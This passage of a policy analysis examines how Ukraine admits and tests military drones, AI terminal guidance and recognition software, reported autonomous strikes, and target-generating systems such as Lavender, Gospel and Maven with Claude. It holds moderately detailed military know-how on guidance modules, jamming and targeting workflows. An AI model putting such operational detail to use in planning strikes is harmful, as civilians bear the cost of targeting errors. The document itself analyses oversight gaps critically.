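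Reviewing each of the 1,526 models codified in eight months separately would overwhelm a three-person commission. It would also be unnecessary, since many models are not weapons and one review could cover a family of ordinary drones that differ only in their motors or batteries. Software that selects targets is different enough to warrant its own review. The public record does not establish that any drone with such software has reached units without legal review, but if one has, Ukraine has ignored a treaty obligation, whatever its purchasing rules allow.

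### What ends with martial law

In *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*, the ministry called the December 2024 purchasing rules a "permanent procedure", meaning that the cabinet no longer had to renew them every year. The rules apply only during martial law, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law*. The certificate-based acceptance of 2025 is part of the same rules, so it should expire with them.

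The suspended flight rules return three months after martial law ends. Resolution 489, on combat trials, is an experiment that also applies under martial law. The ministry gave no end date for the codification reforms of March 2026, so companies might continue to approve their own specifications in peacetime, when Article 36 will still apply.

When martial law ends, Ukraine might not recheck the drones that entered service during the war, because none of the announcements requires the ministry to do so. The US rules for urgent needs, by comparison, require the military services to study such equipment within a year and decide whether to keep it. Without a similar rule, Ukraine could return to strict admission for new drones while keeping thousands of older ones whose software only the manufacturer had tested.

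Ukraine is also preparing stricter quality control. NACP's *Прес-реліз до проєкту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, a press release on a draft cabinet resolution, describes a state quality-assurance system compatible with NATO's, with the Defence Ministry in charge. The system would have little effect on drones, which the armed forces buy in the largest numbers, as long as the drone exemption lasts.

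### Evidence on drone quality

The ministry does not appear to have published a defect rate for drones or a count of rejected batches, so outsiders cannot tell whether quality fell after companies took over more of the checks.

The most widely repeated figure comes from Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who supports the armed forces. In September 2025 he wrote that up to 60 percent of the first-person-view (FPV) drones the state ordered were unusable or needed rework, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (2025). FPV drones are small aircraft that an operator steers by live video. The figure is Sternenko's estimate, not the result of an inspection.

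He blamed delivery times of one to six months and the General Staff's practice of telling the ministry which drones to buy. LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) likewise found that the drones were in stock but that soldiers questioned their quality and relevance. A well-made drone can become useless if the enemy learns to jam its radio frequency while it sits in a warehouse. More inspections would not prevent this, and slow ones would make it more likely.

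On the same day, the ministry announced that a new purchasing procedure had saved more than 500 million hryvnias (about $12 million), according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says*. This did not answer the complaint, because a lower price does not show that the drones work. In March 2026 the ministry addressed one of Sternenko's points with a new order, which bases drone requirements on battlefield data and proven effectiveness, according to NACP (2026).

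Manufacturers have also asked for more checks. The National Association of the Defence Industry of Ukraine urged the ministry to make quality control mandatory in a purchase of hundreds of thousands of FPV drones guided by fiber-optic cable, according to Censor.NET's *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*. It warned that the cheapest and least suitable products might otherwise win. Established companies benefit from keeping out cheap competitors, but they also know how easily a supplier can skimp on quality.

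NACP's monitoring supports the general concern. Its *Summarized general information on the implementation of the program measures* states that existing production controls cannot completely rule out deliveries of defective weapons. By the end of October 2025, the government had fully or partly carried out only three of the 13 measures meant to fix this. About four months later, the cabinet further reduced state quality control of drones.

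A manufacturer may have to vouch for parts it did not make, and its certificate might miss problems with them. In 2026, for example, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, publicly questioned the quality of warheads in a strike by FP-2 drones. The manufacturer, Fire Point, replied that it buys the warheads from other companies and that every twentieth one is cut open for inspection, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*. The FP-2 is a long-range drone, so it may fall outside the new certificate rule.

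Software faults are harder to find than physical ones by cutting a device open. Ukrainian soldiers told Defence Blog that Latvian-made AtlasPro reconnaissance drones delivered in 2022 had failed operational tests and were in storage because of software errors and poor reliability (*Ukrainian troops halt use of AtlasPro recon drones*). They were foreign drones and not weapons, but users discovered the faults only after delivery.

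State involvement does not guarantee quality either. In 2023 the ministry ordered 55 HAWK drones despite clear defects and paid 650 million hryvnias in advance, but received only one by the deadline, according to an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Bihus.info summarized in *Defense Ministry procured substandard drones from company owned by former MP's wife* (Court, 2023). Purchases by military units also carry risks. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, alleges that a former brigade commander and others embezzled public money in a purchase of 580 FPV drones.

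The ministry justifies faster approval partly by the industry's growth. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and now has more than 500. The ministry argued that shorter codification would help halt Russia's advance and keep Ukraine ahead in "every technological cycle". Soldiers may die while a better drone awaits approval, and placing a state inspector at each of 500 companies could well create a bottleneck.

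This is a good argument for dropping the confirmation of need, the aviation paperwork and perhaps the inspection of every delivery. It is weaker for target-recognition software, because a unit notices at once when a drone fails to take off but may never learn that one hit the wrong vehicle.

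## AI target recognition and battlefield software in Ukraine

Ukraine's published admission rules include no test of whether a drone's software can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, but Ukrainian forces already use such software widely. In October 2024, only dozens of systems that used AI or computer vision were in use, on a small part of the fleet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. By 2026, Ukrainian forces were striking targets with more than 70 such systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones, and the ministry wanted every drone at the front to have the technology.

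The main tools are recognition software that finds vehicles and people in drone video, terminal guidance, and Delta, the armed forces' battlefield software. Delta gathers sightings from many sources and passes them to units on a shared map.

### Terminal guidance

The final approach is often the hardest part of an FPV drone's flight. Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 meters, hills and buildings block the radio signal, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. With terminal guidance, the pilot can hand control to software before the drone enters the jammed area.

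Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, describes this process for the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, flies the drone to the area by live video and looks for a target. After confirming the target, the pilot switches on the lock, and the software flies the drone into it, even if the target is moving at up to 80 kilometers an hour. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio link lasts, and the drone continues on its own if the link fails.

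A similar module from a company called The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target in the video and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

A person therefore decides what to attack and when, and the drone steers itself to the target. Under the US directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous, like the imagined drone in pick mode. But the situation can change after the pilot decides. At 60 kilometers an hour, a drone needs 30 seconds to cover 500 meters. If a civilian car stops beside the target in that time and the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack. Geneva Call advises Ukrainian crews to keep watching during an attack so that they can suspend it, but terminal guidance is most useful when crews have lost the link and can do neither. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, but a drone,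 unlike a shell, can follow a moving truck into a crowded street.

### Recognition software

Recognition software detects an object in the video, classifies it, for example as a tank or a person, and tracks it. Bondar found that developers had extended its range from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and to two kilometers in good conditions.

One such product, ZIR, is a module about the size of a bar of soap. Its makers trained the software on publicly available data to identify objects including tanks, artillery, infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. Recognizing civilian cars could help a pilot avoid them, but soldiers also travel in ordinary vehicles, so a correct label does not establish whether a car is a lawful target. CSIS reports ZIR's range and precision but not how often the software confuses types of vehicle.

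The software normally draws a box around an object, and the pilot decides whether to attack it. This check is strongest when the pilot can identify the object without the software. Radio Svoboda quoted a remark that AI can mark a target from a kilometer away even when the user may not see it. That is an advantage against a camouflaged tank, but a pilot who approves an attack on something they can't make out is relying on the software to identify it.

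Analysts behind the front also use recognition software. The Defense Ministry's Avengers team developed models that search live drone video in Vezha, part of Delta. The software ranks video streams by how much is happening in them, so people don't spend hours watching empty fields. At the time of Bondar's study, people still did most of the work of classifying what they saw and recording it on the map. A false alarm at this stage may waste an analyst's time, but it need not lead to a strike if the analyst catches it.

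### Delta

Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Commanders and many ordinary soldiers can see the results on a phone or tablet. Delta also tracks Ukraine's own drones, which matters because the country uses around 400 types and its units sometimes jam one another's aircraft.

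According to CSIS, a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Delta does not make that decision, but the commander may have seen the target only as a symbol on Delta's map. If an analyst or algorithm mislabels a vehicle, Delta can spread the mistake to many units at once.

Geneva Call recommends confirming a target through two independent sources where feasible. In shared software, two reports from the same drone video can look independent. Delta does help with one kind of precaution by including a map of cultural heritage sites that planners should avoid.

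Zvook, a tool connected to Delta, uses a network of microphones to detect drones and missiles. It produces false positives 1.6 percent of the time, according to Bondar's study. Zvook's developers measured this kind of error, but most published figures on Ukrainian targeting software omit it.

### Tests before combat

Companies test their own software first, as they do the rest of the drone. They can also work with Brave1, which The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes as a state-backed organization launched in April 2023 to coordinate the development of military technology.

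The ministry already has part of what it would need for an independent test of recognition software. The Avengers team keeps a validation dataset, a collection of images separate from those developers use for training. For a given Russian tank, the images show it in different colors, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The team uses the dataset to compare models and measure false positives. Bondar describes this as a way to improve the models, not as a test they must pass before the military buys them. The dataset would also need many pictures of tractors, buses and ambulances to measure the danger to civilians.

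In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1 announced the results of a large trial of terminal guidance. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) reported that seven companies entered multirotor drones with propellers or frames "larger than 10 inches" and a payload of at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass. Six companies passed, and the organizers recommended their products for purchase.

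The trial was useful because all the companies faced the same task. But three attempts are too few to measure reliability. A drone that hits its target half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 30 percent of the time would pass about one time in five.

The trial also provided little evidence about target selection. The scenario had one target vehicle, and neither the ministry nor LB.ua mentioned decoys, civilian vehicles or jamming. Software that locks onto the only moving vehicle on a range might choose poorly on a road with ten vehicles. Brave1 used jamming in another trial, in which drones from eight companies flew missions of up to 25 kilometers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. That trial also measured range and hits.

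The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the September trial as the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. By then, Ukrainian forces had been using such guidance in combat for about two years. They had therefore fielded the earlier products before this common test, although the makers had presumably tested them individually.

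### Trials in combat

Some products go from the test range to a small number of military units. In the summer of 2024, the US company Shield AI sent Ukraine a few V-BAT reconnaissance drones. In a later demonstration on a test range, one kept working while seven jammers operated at once. Ukrainian troops then flew a V-BAT 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defense battery and sent the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the drones.

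The armed forces have since approved a concept for using AI and formed special units to try it in combat and report back to developers, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI*. Foreign companies can enter the "Test in Ukraine" program. In May 2026 Brave1 announced that a Dutch company had tested automatic targeting on a Ukrainian interceptor drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine*.

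Developers can respond quickly to what units tell them. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all its sensors remotely. Makers of recognition software also retrain their models as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Installing a ZIR module on a new kind of drone takes longer, from several weeks to a month, because engineers must adjust the module to the aircraft.

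Much of the training material is combat video. The ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labeled frames, most of them from Delta. *Enter the killer robots*, Kramer's May 2026 article in the New York Times, reports more than 5 million annotated videos, which would be a far larger collection. The ministry also gives foreign companies access, on condition that Ukraine receives the models they train.

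This cycle can repeat mistakes as well as correct them. If an analyst labels a destroyed tractor as an armored vehicle, the next model may learn that similar tractors are targets. Someone has to check the labels against evidence other than the original operator's opinion.

### Whether combat feedback amounts to testing

Ukrainian officials treat success at the front as the best proof that a weapon works. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, said the state would buy only what "actually flies, hits targets" and has proven itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov signs order on new approach to defense procurement of UAVs* (2026). He also promised to expand autonomous interceptor technology that had already worked in combat, as Defence Industry Europe reported in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*.

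The US drone maker Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and ruined its reputation. More tests against the old requirements would not have revealed the problem. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, which is more resistant to jamming.

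Like a good operational test, combat use involves typical soldiers and real conditions, but it lacks an evaluator who knows what every target was. Testers on a range know a vehicle is military because they put it there, but the people judging a strike at the front often have only the video that led the pilot to attack.

| Question | Range trial | Combat feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Does the drone hit its target? | Yes, if there are enough attempts | Yes, if someone sees the impact |
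| Does jamming stop it? | Only if testers use realistic jammers | Usually clear to the crew |
| Does it confuse civilian and military vehicles? | Only if testers include both | Rarely clear without a later investigation |
| Does it attack friendly troops? | Only if testers simulate them | Sometimes clear from casualties, but the cause may not be |
| Has an update made it worse? | Yes, if testers repeat the trial | Slowly, if units record the software version |

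The largest gap in the evidence is strikes that nobody observes, because the pilot may lose the video just when the software is flying the drone alone. A second drone can film the impact, but units are more likely to send one to film a strike on a valuable target than on an ordinary truck, so the strikes with good footage may differ from the rest.

Friendly fire is probably discovered more often than harm to civilians, because a unit will notice that its own soldiers are missing, though it may blame an enemy drone. Civilians hurt in Russian-controlled territory have no easy way to report the strike to the Ukrainian unit responsible.

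Geneva Call's booklet recommends most of the steps needed to make combat use a better test. It says crews should keep video and a log of each mission, check afterwards for harm to civilians, compare the result with the plan and maintain statistics. Doing this for every attack may be impossible for an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. But the ministry could choose a random sample of strikes, send another drone to inspect each site where it is safe enough, and record which software version made the attack. Even a small sample would let the ministry estimate an error rate, which it cannot do from records of successful strikes alone.

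### How much guidance improves hit rates

The best-known performance figures come from Bondar's interviews. People from several military organizations and companies agreed that terminal guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Kirichenko (2025) reports a similar success rate with terminal guidance but a much higher rate without it, 30–50 percent.

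| Reported result | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| From 10–20% to 70–80% | CSIS | Interviewees' estimates of how often attacks succeed |
| From 30–50% to about 80% | Kirichenko | Accuracy of FPV drone strikes |
| Six of seven companies passed | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | At least two hits in three attempts on a range |
| Tenfold increase during 2026 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Number of successful strikes with AI guidance |
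| 70% detected, in 2.2 seconds | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Enemy equipment visible in Vezha video |

The two starting points may reflect pilots of different skill. Operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent. Guidance would then help beginners far more than experts. This would be valuable to an army short of trained pilots, since soldiers can learn the automatic functions in less than a day.

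Other evidence makes a large improvement plausible. Bondar reports that units with guided drones often need one or two per target, instead of the eight or nine they needed before. At a success rate of 12 percent, an attacker needs about eight drones on average for one hit, and at 75 percent, the average is between one and two. But the number of drones per target may come from the same people as the success rates, so it can't be treated as independent confirmation.

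None of these sources describes a controlled comparison, in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without guidance. Units may save the more expensive drones for better pilots or easier conditions. If a unit counts only drones that get as far as locking on, its success rate leaves out those that crash or lose their signal earlier. Interviewees also counted hits within a "reasonable radius" as successes, though such a hit might disable a tank without destroying it.

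The tenfold increase is in the number of hits, not the hit rate. Units could have achieved it by launching ten times as many guided drones as in January, without any improvement in the software. The increase is still good evidence that guidance has spread quickly.

The 70 percent detection rate also does not measure how often the software mistakes other objects for enemy vehicles. If a video shows 100 enemy vehicles and the software finds 70, the rate is the same whether it also marks two tractors as enemy vehicles or 50. The ministry's announcement does not give a false-alarm rate, although the Avengers team's validation images should be enough to calculate one.

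### Drones that choose their own targets

Bondar's study, whose evidence runs to about the end of 2024, found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was not good enough. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described broadly the same situation in June 2025.

Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has since described an earlier exception. He told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten AI-controlled quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years before. The operators had no video or radio connection, and the drones would attack whatever they saw. People later flew other drones to the site and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August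 2026, calls his account the only evidence of soldiers killed in this way.

The account is specific, but it comes from one person in the industry, who gave it long after the event. Even if it is accurate, one attack by ten drones would not show that Ukrainian forces use such weapons routinely.

On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia while apparently heading for a gas station, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which draws on a New York Times article. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they recovered a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software. Ukraine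 has an interest in the finding, and the presence of software that can select a target does not by itself prove that the software did so on a particular flight. But the code is stronger evidence than an interview because other experts could examine it.

CSIS's 2026 article on autonomy, which Bondar co-wrote, seems to contradict itself about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous systems. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. But it also calls the V2U fully autonomous and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

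Different definitions explain much of the disagreement. CSIS defines end-to-end autonomy as a drone's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. The US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is much broader and includes a drone that flies a route planned by a person and then picks a vehicle to attack at the end of it. Both sides may therefore have used autonomous weapons, in the directive's sense, without achieving end-to-end autonomy.

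Ukraine is also automating the interception of Russia's Shahed drones. One system automates 95 percent of the process, from launch to the destruction of the target, and passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. That figure describes the degree of automation, not the success rate, but UNITED24 Media separately reports success rates of up to 95 percent for interceptors with AI assistance. Intercepting a Shahed endangers people less than a ground attack does because the drone has no crew, but the software must still distinguish it from friendly aircraft, and debris can fall on a town.

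### Ukraine's policy on human control

The ministry says publicly that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. UNITED24 Media reports that current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Bondar found that neither law nor policy defined "autonomous weapons system". Without a definition, a commander might be unsure whether the ban covers a drone that picks a target only after losing its radio link.

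The government decided early on not to regulate military AI at home. A 2024 white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation left defense out of its plans, arguing that restrictions on Ukraine alone would help an aggressor that ignored them, according to Elbuz's *The Ministry of Digitization presents an approach*. Bondar told GZERO Media that the paper has no legal force and that it rejects limits on military AI while promising to follow international law. The paper could not remove Ukraine's duty under Article 36 to review new weapons, but no domestic rule requires a responsible-AI assessment.

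Ukraine supports more demanding standards internationally. Its submission to the United Nations on military AI cites its support for international calls for responsible military AI in 2023 and 2024. It also lists the US-led Political Declaration, which calls for rigorous testing. The September 2026 trial was a step toward meeting that commitment, although it tested only a narrow use.

Officials disagree publicly about how far autonomy should go. Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's Defense AI Center, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "reaching 100% autonomy" (*Ukraine bets on battlefield AI*). The same month Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, called for drones that can identify targets independently (Cyber Daily, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*, 2026). Fedorov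 told Kramer that only autonomous weapons could guarantee security. Some commanders thought his vision of robots replacing soldiers had little to do with the war they were fighting.

Critics doubt that keeping a person in the loop provides much protection. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, called the idea "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to a machine that is faster and seems authoritative. He also accepts that a country fighting for its existence will use whatever it has. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wants clearer rules.

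Hoskins's criticism applies more to recognition software than to terminal guidance. A pilot makes a real choice by finding a truck in the video and then locking onto it, but may not be making one when given a few seconds to approve the software's box around a distant shape.

Fedorov responded to concerns about lethal AI by saying "the risks are not as high as you think". His aides said the technology mostly identifies equipment, not soldiers. That should reduce the danger to people on foot, but not to people in a misidentified car. The ministry does list infantry among the targets in its training data, so the focus on equipment may not last.

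Bondar gives a more practical reason for keeping a person involved, calling it "more like a safety measure". On that view, operators could give up more control as the software becomes reliable. The ministry would then need to know how often the software picks the wrong target, which the published hit rates do not measure.

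## Target-selection software in Gaza and in US operations of 2026

Israel and the United States have used software that goes further than Ukraine's Delta by proposing which people or buildings to attack. Armed forces call such programs decision-support systems. An officer still approves the strike, and an ordinary bomb or missile carries it out, so armed forces can use the software in war without the reviews that a new weapon would need.

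### Why weapons review can miss this software

Suppose an intelligence unit has a program that searches phone records and satellite pictures and lists 500 buildings as likely command posts. An officer approves one, and a pilot hits it with a guided bomb. Lawyers reviewed that type of bomb years ago, and testers know how far from its aim point it usually lands. Under Directive 3000.09 the bomb is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But if the program listed that building by mistake, a bomb that works as tested will still hit the wrong building.

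The directive classifies weapons, but Just Security notes that in the war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after aiming and firing. The table compares the US checks on this kind of software with those on the search-mode drone.

| Check | Search-mode drone | Software that proposes targets to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Required | Only if lawyers treat the software as a weapon or part of one |
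| Developmental and operational testing | Required by Directive 3000.09 | Not required by the directive, though other purchasing rules may call for tests |
| AI ethical principles | Apply | Apply, but no senior official has to confirm it |
| Authorization to operate | Required | Required |
| Senior review | Required | Not triggered |

Lawyers could interpret some of these rules more broadly. Article 36 covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as a new weapon, and software that selects people as potential targets for an air force arguably changes that force's method of warfare. But neither the United States nor Israel is bound by Article 36. The CSIS argument that such software can count as an autonomous weapon is also weakest when an officer approves every target.

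A legal review of every map and spreadsheet that officers use to plan strikes would achieve little, which is a good reason not to review all planning software as if it were a weapon. A program that rates people by how much they resemble known militants is different, because the officer who receives the rating can't easily retrace how the software produced it.

For each strike, the law of war still requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that the target is military. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) examines this duty in connection with decision-support systems. An officer who does not know how often the software is wrong cannot judge how much verification its suggestions need.

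### How Lavender and Gospel work

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that the Israeli military says militants use, while Lavender marks people. Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and had worked with AI that generated targets.

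By their account, the developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features those people shared and then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of incriminating features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

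Anyone rated above a certain threshold became a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, which the air force could then bomb.

In earlier wars, officers cross-checked the evidence on each person they meant to kill at home, to confirm that he was a senior militant and establish where he lived and when he was there. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After October 7 the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank, and the officers said it could not identify tens of thousands of people this way.

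### The sample that led to Lavender's approval

Officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked, and concluded that it had correctly identified 90 percent of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender for general use. From then on, according to the officers, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone.

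For suspected junior militants, the remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. This could detect that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother or son. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping an approval. At that pace, ten officers could review 37,000 names in about 21 hours each.

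Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. If 10 percent were errors, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. If the staff found that rate by checking 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

The real number of errors was probably higher. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the total depended on where officers set the threshold. On days when they ran out of targets, they lowered it and attacked people against whom the evidence was weaker. If, for example, the error rate was 10 percent among the 20,000 people with the highest ratings and 20 percent among the next 17,000, the list would contain 5,400 errors, but a sample taken before officers lowered the threshold would still show 90 percent accuracy.

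The staff who checked the sample may also have defined "Hamas operative" too broadly. Hamas governed Gaza, so people affiliated with it included police officers and rescue workers as well as fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included civil defense workers. If the staff used the term as loosely, they could have counted a rescue worker as a correct result.

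Lavender was also only one step in the process, so a test of it alone would miss errors made in other steps. The magazine reports that the intended target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell, because officers had not verified his location in real time. If the tracking were also right 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, the target would be both correctly identified and at home in only 81 percent of strikes.

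These figures describe a list of possible targets, not deaths, and the public does not know how many of those people Israel attacked. The officers disagree about timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save bombs, while another described tens of thousands of names going into the tracking programs some weeks later.

The error rate also understates the danger to civilians, because it covers only the marked men. Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If the marked man was himself a civilian, the strike might have no military value.

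Checking a random sample by hand is a reasonable way to begin a test, and it produced an error rate, a figure that the makers of most Ukrainian targeting software have not published for their products. But the army then relied on that result instead of examining each individual. It is unclear whether anyone had decided beforehand what error rate would be acceptable, or repeated the check when the threshold changed.

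### The Israeli denial and later inquiries

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians for every strike.

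A lecture by an Israeli officer contradicts part of the denial. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center spoke at Tel Aviv University, and +972 obtained the footage and slides. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that the army first used it in May 2021, and that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Such a system makes predictions about individuals, regardless of what the IDF calls it. He also insisted that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's statement.

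It is harder to determine whether analysts examined each target. The directives may have required an examination even if officers in a target room spent only 20 seconds on a name. If the army formally approved that practice, as +972's sources say, it waived the requirement. If the officers acted against their orders, they ignored it. If the IDF's account is correct, the analysts examined each target as the directives required.

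The six officers had direct experience, and several independently gave similar accounts. But they are anonymous, and some important details, including the 20 seconds, come from one person. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. It still thought the evidence suggested that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

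Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". It warned that using them risked violating the rules that protect civilians. The finding about data supports the officers' complaints about unreliable inputs, but it is not a second measurement of Lavender's error rate.

Less is known about Gospel's accuracy. An earlier +972 investigation, excerpted in Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023), reported that it could generate targets almost automatically and far faster than earlier methods. One source in that article said the army knew exactly how much civilian harm to expect in every home, but the Lavender investigation reported that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. The articles may describe different periods or kinds of strike, but a commander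 who trusted a wrong count could not have judged correctly whether a strike was proportionate.

Israel does not appear to have published the sample check on Lavender or any test of Gospel. It is also unclear whether Israeli military lawyers reviewed either tool before the war.

### Maven and Claude

The main US counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over and developed the present version, the Maven Smart System. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists its three main functions as generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing damage after a strike.

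A US strike plan normally passes through several offices. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Other specialists choose munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the results into orders for units. Maven brings much of this work into one program. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven as a replacement for eight or nine separate systems.

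In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to Maven. Accounts of Claude's role differ. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One writes that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps operators work with Maven's other models. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles.

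These accounts may be partly compatible. If another model finds 500 sites and Claude sorts them when an officer asks for the most important ones, Claude has found no targets but has influenced which ones the officer sees first.

News organizations also reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to plan the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear which tasks Claude performed and how officers checked its output.

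The war with Iran involved far more targets. US forces hit 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), or one every 86 seconds on average. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, by the White House's count. Officers may have had more than 86 seconds to review each target, because several teams could work at once and planners could prepare many strikes before the war. But an error rate of just 1 percent across 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrongly chosen sites.

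Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop reported that he added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This is his command's account of how it works, and Directive 3000.09 contains no rule requiring this.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Claude passed at least one formal check. It was the first commercial large language model that the government authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Such a security authorization would not measure how often Claude omits a warning from a summary or ranks a target using old information. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of Claude in target selection.

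Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on the accuracy of Maven's image recognition. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent.

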